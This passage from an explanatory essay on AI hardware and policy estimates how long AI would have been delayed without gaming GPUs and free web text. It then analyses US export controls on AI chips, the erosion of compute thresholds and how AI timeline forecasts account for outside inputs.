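| Intel, matrix multiplication | 3.9 | 3.9 years | 14 years |
| Intel, average of 14 tasks | 2.5 | 2.6 years | 10 years |

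The estimate of four to eight years comes from the middle of this table. It assumes that researchers would have tuned their software reasonably well and that processors kept doubling every two years.

### Buying more processors

A laboratory doesn't have to wait for one processor to become as fast as a card if it can afford several. Suppose it spends *B* times as much and gets a fraction *e* of the extra machines' combined power. The formula becomes:

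delay = T × log₂(S / (B × e))

A result below zero means no delay. If a laboratory buys eight times as many processors but wastes half their power, B × e is 4. A 16-fold gap then shrinks to fourfold, and the wait falls from eight years to four.

Google took this route with its billion-weight network. Its 16,000 processor cores cost around $1 million, compared with about $20,000 for the later system built from gaming cards, according to The Register (2013). The lower figure probably refers to the three-server version, because spread over the full cluster's 64 cards it would come to about $310 a card, with nothing left for the servers. The two systems ran different calculations, but at face value the prices differ 50-fold. Without gaming cards, a laboratory with $20,000 would have waited 11 years and one with $200,000 under 5, while Google could pay for the processors without waiting.

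AlexNet would have been within reach of many more laboratories. If the 3.9-fold gap in matrix multiplication still held in 2012, eight well-programmed processors, costing about $4,600, could have replaced its two cards. At a 70-fold gap, it would have taken 140 processors, costing about $80,000. Both figures optimistically assume that splitting the work among processors wastes no computing power. Raina and colleagues explain that each correction to the weights depends on the one before, so the work is hard to divide among machines that communicate slowly.

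Higher costs would also have reduced the number of groups that could experiment, which the formula doesn't capture. Money doesn't guarantee that the right people get to try an idea. Google had the larger computer in 2011, but a university group in Toronto built the network that convinced the field.

### Neural-network chips that found no market

Instead of waiting for ordinary processors to improve, AI developers could have turned to chips designed for neural networks, which companies had been selling since the 1980s. An article from SIGARCH lists products from Siemens, Philips, IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, among others. It also describes MANTRA I, a Swiss research machine with a grid of up to 40 by 40 small processors for matrix operations. Some of today's AI chips use similar grids.

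Intel announced its first neural chip, ETANN, in 1989. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 adjustable connections, or weights, so the Lugano network's 12 million weights would have needed almost 1,200 chips. The columnist John Dvorak wrote that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". According to the Computer History Museum, neural networks had few practical uses at the time, though at least one military project tried the chip in a missile's guidance system.

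Intel's next attempt, the Ni1000, could recognise thousands of printed characters a second, compared with 10 to 100 on a personal computer, according to Tech Monitor. That is a larger gain than most in the table above, and it was for a job people wanted done, but the chip never found a mass market.

Hooker blames the cost of designing and improving custom chips without a consumer market to pay for it. A new chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Running the delay formula in reverse gives the time its maker had to earn that back. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a custom chip ten times as fast as those available when its design begins loses its lead 6.6 years later. If the design takes three years, the maker has fewer than four years to sell the chip before ordinary processors catch up.

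When ordinary processors improve more slowly, a custom chip needs less of a speed advantage to be worth making. *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (The Next Platform, 2019) reports Thompson and Spanuth's estimate that a custom chip with a market of about 83,000 units had to be 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013. So the 45-year delay in the table is not credible. If processors had improved by only 10% a year, somebody would have had good reason to build a faster chip for neural networks well before 45 years had passed, provided they could see a market for it.

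### Supercomputers and Google's chip

Scientists also wanted fast matrix arithmetic, and they had larger budgets than AI researchers. But research supercomputers with unusual designs had a poor commercial record. Thinking Machines, which made the highly parallel Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. Later supercomputers mostly linked large numbers of ordinary processors with fast connections. AI researchers could have rented time on them, but that would have been equivalent to buying more ordinary processors.

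Several other parallel chips of the late 2000s also depended on games. AMD's cards were gaming cards, Sony used the Cell processor in the PlayStation 3, and Intel had planned its Larrabee chip as a graphics processor before redirecting it to scientific computing. An estimate of the delay therefore has to specify whether it removes only Nvidia or the whole market for game graphics. If only Nvidia were missing, researchers could have turned to AMD's cards and might have lost only the time needed to write good software. They would have lost most of these chips if there had been no market for game graphics.

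Google began work on its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, in 2013 and put it into use in 2015. It could design the chip for its own data centres, so it didn't need outside customers. The project followed AlexNet by about a year, which suggests that Google was responding to the success of neural networks on graphics cards. If so, the chip would probably have come later without gaming cards. It might still have come, because Google had already spent heavily on training networks with ordinary processors. If design took three years, a company that saw the need in 2015 could have had a chip by 2018.

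### The hardware lottery

Hooker disputes an assumption behind the calculation so far, that researchers would eventually have reached the same results by the same methods. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good or better. On this view, gaming cards helped determine both which kind of AI succeeded and when.

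Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented the standard training method by the 1960s, reinvented it twice by 1988, and used it to train convolutional networks by 1989. The field took about two more decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes much of the wait to ordinary processors, which have to fetch data for matrix multiplication through a narrow channel to memory. Meanwhile, AI researchers favoured programs built from logical rules, which suited the programming languages LISP and Prolog.

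The Intel measurements weaken this explanation. If processors doubled in speed every two years, they became about 1,000 times as fast between 1989 and 2009. A gaming card then added a further speedup of 4 to 70 times. Most of the gain over those two decades came from the general growth in computing power, and less of it came from how well the chip suited the work.

A more general reply draws on the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that the methods which make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On this view, deep learning "won fair and square", as two Google DeepMind engineers put it in another SIGARCH article. Matrix methods should do well on almost any parallel machine because moving data is slow on every kind of chip, and these methods reuse data heavily. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so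 the machine uses each number 1,000 times. The designers of MANTRA I also chose matrix operations, without the influence of gaming cards.

The engineers don't find this conclusive. Researchers favor methods that use matrix multiplication because existing chips are good at it, and the success of those methods leads companies to build more such chips. Few people test methods that need different hardware, so their lack of success is weak evidence against them. The engineers give the example of k-d trees, which let a program find the nearest of many stored points without checking them all, and which saved about as much work as decades of faster chips.

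Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her argument is more persuasive for choices between particular designs than for neural networks as a whole. She cites capsule networks, a newer image-recognition design that researchers struggled to train on specialised chips because it relies on less common operations. If her broader claim is right, the delay formula estimates the delay for neural networks but not for AI in general, because another method might have worked in the meantime.

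### The wait for text

The same test works for web text if we assume that the pages exist but developers have to pay for the text. Ordinary processors got cheaper while researchers waited, but writers' wages don't fall in the same way, so developers would have had to wait for their own budgets to grow.

Paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training for most models, even at very low wages. Spending on training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 0.55 years. At that pace, budgets would have taken about 2 years to grow tenfold and 5.5 years to grow 1,000-fold. But budgets could have grown more slowly, because investors increased them after earlier models had worked. If spending had doubled only every two years, the same growth would have taken 7 to 20 years.

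Licensing text would have shortened the wait, because newspapers, book publishers and legal databases already owned large amounts of it and could have sold copies at little cost. A developer could also have started with a smaller collection and used each passage several times, though the model would have been weaker, at least at first. Better methods might not have made up for the missing text. Raina and colleagues cite experiments from 2001 and 2007 in which simple language programs beat more sophisticated ones because they could learn from far more text.

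If gaming cards and free text had both been missing, the two delays would have partly overlapped. A six-year wait for processors and a four-year wait for text could have run at the same time, taking six years in total. But a laboratory that spent money on text licences would have had less left for processors, which would have lengthened the wait for computing power.

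## Judging a rule on computing power

When AI developers relied on gaming cards, public web pages and free software, a government could hardly restrict those inputs without also restricting gamers, readers and programmers. Developers now train leading models on chips made for AI, which are much easier to restrict separately. The United States has restricted exports of those chips since 2022, and the European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

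### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry of OpenAI and 18 others, makes the fullest case for compute governance. It argues that governments can use chips to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer computing power towards useful projects, and to enforce rules. Chips suit these purposes because they can be detected, withheld and counted, and because very few firms make them.

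Large clusters are detectable because they need a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Chips are excludable because a chip's holder can stop others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at the same time. They are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and test their speed. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

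The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties. It rates data and algorithms low or medium, mainly because people can copy them almost for free once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Those ratings cover whole categories, including private data and secret methods. The inputs that came from outside AI were mostly public, so they do worse:

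| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming cards | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Public web text | No | No | Partly | No |
| Open-source software | No | No | Partly | No |

Gaming cards come closest to passing. They have published speeds, and only a few companies design them. But shops sell them one at a time to millions of people, who can resell them. It is also hard to detect a group of cards large enough to be useful. In 2013, a dozen gaming cards at Stanford could train a billion-weight network, and together they drew about 2.3 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle.

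A regulator can count the words in a collection of web text or the lines in a program, but neither count measures how much an AI developer gains from using the text or program. Millions of people wrote the text, and copies of the text and software are already on computers all over the world. Only chips made for AI pass all four tests, and they have existed in large numbers for less than a decade.

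A rule that passes the tests could work but may still do more harm than good. The paper recommends no particular policy, and its authors disagree about which ones would be desirable. It warns that compute controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power in governments or a few companies.

### When desktop computers became supercomputers

Governments restricted computer exports long before modern AI, and those rules are an example of performance limits affecting consumer products. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, military buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, needed a licence for any computer rated above 2,000.

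In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to come under the controls, and advertised it as a supercomputer. The next year Japan put export controls on a games console, Sony's PlayStation 2, because of fears that someone could use its graphics hardware to guide missiles. By early 2002 the US government had raised its limit for those countries to 190,000, which was 95 times the strictest limit of 1996.

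The formula for the delay without gaming cards also gives how long a limit like this one stays useful. If a government sets the limit at ten times the speed of a good desktop computer, and desktops double in speed every two years, they reach it in 2 × log₂ 10 = 6.6 years. After that, the government has to raise the limit or require licences for ordinary home computers. To avoid licensing household goods, it has to revise the limit regularly or find a way other than chip speed to identify military or AI hardware.

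### From link speed to performance density

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tried to make that distinction using the speed of the links between chips. Its rule restricted sales to China of chips with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and links that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Training a large network takes many chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a gaming card usually works alone, so the limit on links left gaming cards unrestricted, however fast they were.

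Nvidia responded by designing chips with slower links, which it could legally sell to China. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the bureau believed that such chips could still train AI models nearly as well. A year later the bureau dropped the link limit.

The replacement, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), has three criteria. The first is total processing performance, which is calculated like this:

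total processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Multiplying by the number of bits offsets the advantage of shorter numbers, as in Epoch AI's measure of price-performance.

The second criterion is performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. It stops a buyer from getting the same power by ordering more, smaller chips. A chip that scores 6,000 with 800 square millimetres of processing circuits has a density of 7.5. A chip of the same design at a third of the size would score 2,000, but its density would still be 7.5, so the rule would still cover it.

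The third criterion is whether the maker "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. Officials and lawyers look for features that only a data centre would need, such as a socket for very fast connections, and at how the maker advertises the chip. The criteria combine as follows for exports to China:

| Requirement | Data-centre chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | Score of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | Never |
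| Advance notice to the bureau | Score of 2,400–4,800 with a density of 1.6–5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2–5.92 | Score of 4,800 or more |
| Neither | Anything lower | Anything lower |

### Scoring a gaming card

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, shows how the third criterion works. Nvidia advertised about 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, the trick of skipping some weights. The rule doesn't allow for sparsity, so the figure falls by half:

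660.6 × 8 = 5,285

The card is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same (330.3 × 16 = 5,285). Its processing chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is 8.7 (5,285 ÷ 609).

The card is therefore 10% over the 4,800 limit and well over the density limit of 5.92. If Nvidia had made it for data centres, an exporter would have needed a full licence to send it to China, and the bureau would almost certainly have refused to grant one. Because it is a gaming card, the exporter only had to notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping. According to CSET, exporters could send it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam or Britain without a licence.

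The GTX 280, the 2008 card with which this history begins, would have scored about 20. A limit that now applies only to the fastest gaming card would have seemed absurdly high when AI researchers first depended on gaming cards.

The limit will not stay far above consumer products, either. The RTX 5090, which replaced the 4090 in 2025, scores about 6,700. The next card down, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600, which is 15% more than the RTX 4080 before it. Two more improvements of that size would bring its successors to about 4,800, the limit. The same thing happened with the Power Mac, although crossing the limit now requires a notice instead of leading to a probable refusal.

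Asking whom a product is for is also the first of the three questions for identifying an outside input. In both uses, the answer depends partly on what the maker intended and is a poor guide to what a buyer can do with the product. But a rule based only on performance would have treated the 4090 as an AI chip, and most of the people affected would have been gamers.

### The rules in late 2026

Two newer rules have changed the US controls. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January. It lets officials consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory can move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, qualifies.

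The exporter has to meet several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and sales to China can't delay orders from American customers. Shipments of each product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also check who is using the chips remotely.

The second rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with companies that rent chips instead of buying them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and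 social media companies.

It also requires licences to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

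Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined performance score of 12 million. Linked data centres count as one. That is equivalent to 758 H200 chips:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758

At 40% of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They could repeat GPT-3's training in 12 days, but would need nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold therefore exempts smaller customers but would cover a Chinese company trying to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

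The rule limits how fast a customer can compute, whereas the EU's threshold counts total operations in training. Speed is easier to check because the data centre's operator knows how many chips each customer rents. The total is closer to what regulators care about, but measuring it requires adding up operations over the whole training run.

Companies were still working out the effects in early December. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details could change.

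### The 2024 study of consumer cards

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined the concern raised by the exemption for gaming cards. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* simulated what would happen through 2035 if Chinese organisations tried to acquire as many high-end gaming cards as they could.

The study has three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. In the second, they invest on a massive scale and keep their access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the US government would probably respond, and uses it as an upper bound. In the third, better policy and enforcement reduce the buyers' access, which IAPS estimates could cut the number of cards to about a third.

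High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and, on paper, do three to six times as much calculation per dollar. But IAPS estimated that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. If the card costs exactly a tenth as much, it would do about 3.3 times as much training per dollar as the data-centre chip in 2025 and about twice as much in 2035. These figures leave out the cost of the extra servers, electricity, networking and engineering, which would reduce the card's advantage.

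IAPS concluded that a determined effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. That would be enough to train a model like GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the leading laboratories. It would also provide at most about a fifth of the computing power IAPS expected from AI chips made in China. As those chips improve, there is less reason to use gaming cards. The January 2026 rule also reduces the need for them, because a company that can get a licensed H200 has little use for 4090s.

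IAPS advised the bureau to keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now. It hoped a technical definition would eventually replace the test of what a maker designed or marketed a chip for, but it knew of no definition that chip designers could not work around. In the meantime, it wanted the bureau to monitor sales, stop exempting any future gaming card that proved very good for large AI jobs, and refuse exemptions to buyers already on its restricted lists.

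That advice still looks sensible. The study's numbers are forecasts from 2024 and depend heavily on how fast China's own chip industry grows, which IAPS could not know. Its main conclusion is more likely to hold, because data-centre chips have been improving faster than gaming cards and their makers have commercial reasons to keep the two products distinct.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

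Some AI rules use thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, which brings duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for its reporting duty, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

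These thresholds become outdated as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train models above the threshold, so a rule meant for a few rich companies gradually covers others. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so models that the rule would once have covered fall below the threshold.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimated that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in early 2024. The table shows how that would change if calculation per dollar improved 1.43-fold and algorithms three- to sixfold each year. These rates come from earlier estimates.

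| Years later | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for the same ability | Cost of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.7–3.3 × 10^25 | $12–23 million |
| 2 | $49 million | 0.3–1.1 × 10^25 | $1.4–5.4 million |
| 3 | $34 million | 0.5–3.7 × 10^24 | $0.2–1.3 million |

The number of operations needed for an ability that first required 10^26 would fall by 90%, to the EU's threshold of 10^25, in 1.3 to 2.1 years. Over the same period, the cost of performing 10^26 operations would fall by 37–53%. Better algorithms therefore weaken these thresholds much more than cheaper chips do.

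Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold only needs to cover the most capable models of its time. The 2024 paper predicted that the compute needed for any given ability would fall, but that the compute needed to match the frontier would keep rising. If so, regulators could let models with only older abilities fall below the threshold and concentrate on those with the newest ones.

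Kaplan disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, which weakens that reply. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. If the compute behind every leading model had grown fivefold a year since then, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by 2026, at least 25 times what those Claude models used. A rule based only on whether a model's training passed 10^26 operations would not cover them, though the EU's lower threshold would cover any above 10^25.

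Kaplan's statement also shows that compute can be hard to measure. Outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind Claude models, and only Anthropic and the companies that rent it chips could correct them. The total also depends on whether a company includes trial runs and other research compute, so two honest companies might report different figures. The paper's "high" rating for quantifiability is fair for hardware, since inspectors can count chips, but generous for training runs.

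Once a developer has trained a model and released its weights, controls on training can't undo the release. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models of any kind within about a year. The comparison used benchmarks, on which small models may look better than they are in everyday use, so the true gap is probably somewhat longer. The short gap also depends on developers continuing to release good models for anyone to download.

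A rule on training compute may therefore affect when an ability becomes widely available more than whether it does. The paper accepts this and suggests that governments use the delay to build defences. A year could be enough to fix known security holes in important software, but it is a short time to pass most legislation.

Regulators can slow the erosion by reviewing their thresholds, which the paper recommends doing at least every year. The EU's law allows the European Commission to change the threshold and to apply the same duties to a particular model below it. Regulators could also put duties on the company instead of each model, so that a developer with one very large model must also report on its smaller ones. Some dangerous models will fall below any reasonable threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The 2023 executive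 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### The burden on other users

AI's larger share of the chip market makes controls easier to justify than they were in 2010. Data centres bring in more than nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, so a rule on its best chips mostly affects the AI industry. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, chips for AI data centres made up less than 1% of all advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule that covers only those chips exempts almost every phone, laptop and car.

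The size of the AI industry also makes the controls more effective. A laboratory that loses access to AI chips can't easily go back to 2012 hardware, because today's leading models need a kind of cluster that no other industry builds in quantity. By contrast, a ban on the GTX 280 would have delayed a researcher only until ordinary processors caught up or the laboratory bought more of them.

The first argument against such a rule is the burden of working out whether it applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant public comments on its 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. One commenter wrote that the new rules affected tens of millions of items that companies had to mark, analyse or otherwise handle. Another warned that smaller companies would stop legal sales because they could not tell what was allowed. The bureau denied that the rule was too complex to understand, but it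 simplified the performance calculation.

The November 2026 rule may already be having that effect. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. If that is right, the rule has at least temporarily cut off supplies to local hospitals, banks and universities that use data centres there, and to anyone renting chips to Chinese companies. The report covers only the first week, and shipments could resume once exporters have licences.

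Export controls could also become less effective over time by encouraging a separate chip supply chain that the United States can't see or control. Customers who can't buy American chips have a reason to buy from other suppliers, and the Chinese government has a reason to support those suppliers. Supporters of the controls reply that building a separate supply chain is extremely hard, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and that even a temporary lead is worth having. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much longer the controls make that lead last.

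On balance, the case for controls is much stronger for chips made for AI than for products ordinary people buy. A control on gaming cards would burden millions of people to close off what IAPS found to be a secondary source of computing power. The case for controlling AI chips depends more on the control's purpose. Requiring developers to report large training runs places little burden on them and leaves them free to continue. Cutting off a whole country is far more burdensome, so it needs better evidence that the delay will prevent serious harm.

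### Questions to ask of a proposed rule

1. **Who else uses the thing it controls?** Look for the share of buyers who have nothing to do with the harm, and check it again every year, because Nvidia's customers changed almost completely in a decade.
2. **Does the rule depend on what a product can do or on what its maker intended?** Performance is easier to test, while intent does more to protect ordinary buyers. A rule that uses both needs to state which one decides a close case.
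3. **Who can check the numbers?** A data centre can confirm how many chips a customer rents. If only the developer knows how much compute it used, the rule needs audits or penalties for false reports.
4. **When will the limit go out of date?** Divide the limit by the level of today's ordinary products and work out how many years of progress that gap represents. For a limit on training compute, do the same with the rate of algorithmic progress.
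5. **What will the rule miss?** Small specialised models and models that people have already downloaded need other protections, such as screening orders for dangerous biological materials.
6. **What will people do if they lose access, and how long will it take them?** The answer gives the length of the delay, and so the time available to prepare.
7. **Would a rule on use work as well?** Limits on an input apply before anyone has done harm, so they fall on harmless projects too. They are easiest to defend when the possible damage is too large to compensate for afterwards.

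## Checking a forecast for missing inputs

Anyone who sets a compute threshold has to guess how fast AI will advance. The best-known forecasts include cheaper hardware, which is the largest outside input, but most don't separately account for public text, free software or the research that improves chips. Leaving out an input does little harm as long as it keeps growing at its old pace. At least one famous forecast was wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress, which is largely specific to AI.

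### Listing the inputs

The easiest forecast to check is one that multiplies a few growth rates. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, multiply three:

1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year, which would be a factor of 10 billion over a decade.

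A reader can check a forecast like this by listing its numbers and applying the three-question test for outside inputs to each one. Investment is AI-specific, and algorithmic progress mostly is, though some of it comes from text and tools made outside AI. Hardware is mixed. Genewein and colleagues attribute the hardware figure of 1.5 to Moore's law and related improvements, which have continued at about that rate for six decades. But Nvidia's own breakdown suggests that most of the recent gains came from designing chips for neural networks.

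On a log scale, hardware accounts for 17% of the growth in this forecast, investment for 38% and algorithms for 45%. The share from outside AI can't exceed 17% unless some of the algorithmic progress also came from outside.

The next step is to look for inputs that the forecast depends on but doesn't quantify. Text is the obvious one here. Genewein and colleagues mention that developers could run out of good data, and think developers may get around this by training models on what they do in simulations and the real world. That may well be right, but it is an assumption, so it belongs on the list.

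### Three models that go further

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used "biological anchors" to forecast when developers could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. She made several guesses at the compute required, including one based on the human brain and another based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She then projected three inputs, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* lists as hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. Her median date was around 2050.

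Cotra did include the main outside input. One critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that her model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that checks her inputs against later data from Epoch AI, finds that she was close on hardware prices and spending. She left out the growth in the length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved threefold a year.

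Together these errors gave her growth in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. At her rate, a thousandfold increase takes 5.4 years, and at the real rate it takes 2.9. On a log scale, the algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap:

ln (3.0 / 1.3) / ln (10.7 / 3.6) = 0.836 / 1.089 = 77%

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet and assumed slower progress on harder tasks, but later research found faster progress on them.

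Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop by dividing research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and letting AI take over more of them as it improved. Hardware progress is therefore partly an outside input and partly a product of AI. His median date for AGI was in the early 2040s. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), also includes hardware research, as well as the cost of quickly expanding production of computing equipment and other capital.

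The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. The model's inputs include compute, human researchers and the help those researchers get from AI. It leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, and it assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his own median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might be a tighter limit.

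In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. It did not change how it treated data and hardware research. It also had not updated its series of past and projected inputs since December, although one forecaster, Brendan Halstead, now expected more spending on AI infrastructure.

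| Forecast | Where outside progress enters | What has no separate input |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Hardware prices | Longer training runs, text |
| Davidson, 2023 | Hardware prices and hardware research | Longer training runs |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Inside the projected supply of compute | Text, hardware research |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | The hardware factor of 1.5 | Text |

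Adding parameters doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a rival model with eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The METR model starts from current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, which include any outside progress but don't show it separately. A forecaster using it has to break down both rates, as in the earlier estimate of the outside share.

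### The cost of leaving an input out

Suppose outside inputs supplied a share *s* of past growth, but a forecaster credits all of it to AI research and spending. Those two really supplied 1 − *s*, so the forecaster overstates their effect by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

| Outside share of growth | Where the figure comes from | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Central hardware estimate since 2020 | 1.05 times |
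| 13% | Upper hardware estimate since 2020 | 1.15 times |
| 28% | Upper estimate for 2010–2020 | 1.4 times |
| 89% | Growth in training compute, 1952–2010 | 9 times |
| 99% | Invented | 100 times |

The error grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. A forecaster in 2005 who thought AI researchers' budgets had produced the growth in training compute would have been badly wrong about what a bigger budget could do. For growth since 2020, the error is about 15% at the top of the range.

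The forecast itself may still come out right. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, of which outside inputs supply a factor of 1.43 and AI research and spending supply the other 10.5. The forecaster who credits AI with everything would do as follows:

| What happens next | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps its pace | 15× | 15× |
| Outside progress stops | 15× | 10.5× |
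| AI research and spending grow half as fast, on a log scale | 3.9× | 4.6× |

In the first row the mistake is harmless, because the trend continues in the same way whatever caused it. The mistake matters only when outside inputs speed up or slow down relative to the others. In the last row the forecaster expects too sharp a slowdown because they forgot that chips would keep getting cheaper. This version of the error could mislead someone estimating how much a pause in AI spending would achieve.

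The same formula gives the delay if an outside input stops improving. In the forecast by Genewein and colleagues, *s* is at most 17%. If hardware stopped getting cheaper and nothing else changed, reaching the effective compute they expect in ten years would take up to about twelve.

### A stock that runs out

Public text is the clearest example of an input whose growth can change suddenly, because developers are drawing on a stock that people built up over decades. Website owners have also closed part of that stock to new crawling. A developer can use more text every year at a steady rate until none is left to add, so a forecaster can't tell from past growth when the supply will run out.

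How long a stock lasts depends surprisingly little on its size. Under the usual rule for large training runs, fivefold growth in compute means 2.24 times as much text each year. If the usable stock were ten times what a leading model reads today, it would last:

ln 10 / ln 2.24 = 2.9 years

Doubling the stock of text would make it last only ten months longer. Training on every passage four times, which reduces quality only slightly, would add 1.7 years. These figures assume that all the growth in compute goes into the first stage of training, but developers now put much of their compute into practice tasks, which need less text. A forecaster should still ask what will replace the text when it runs out and whether the replacement will cost money. If developers have to buy an outside input they used to collect for free, the spending forecast has to rise to cover it.

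### A supply shock

Forecasters usually project the price of calculation as a smooth line. The memory shortage of 2026 is a reminder that prices can also jump. As an illustration, suppose memory makes up a fifth of the cost of an AI server and its price triples. The server then costs 1.4 times as much, which wipes out nearly a year of normal progress in price-performance:

ln 1.4 / ln 1.43 = 0.94 years

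But price-performance accounts for only a small part of the growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the same price rise delays it by about six weeks (ln 1.4 / ln 15 = 0.12 years).

A physical shortage of memory would do more harm, because a company couldn't get around it by spending more. AI's own demand also helped cause this shock. A model that projects hardware prices and AI spending separately will miss this effect, because spending can triple in it without raising prices. *GATE* handles this better because it makes rapid expansion expensive.

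### An unplanned arrival

An outside input can also appear that nobody had on the list. Graphics cards did the Lugano team's core arithmetic 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.48-fold a year, so a fortyfold gain was worth more than nine years of normal growth:

ln 40 / ln 1.48 = 9.4 years

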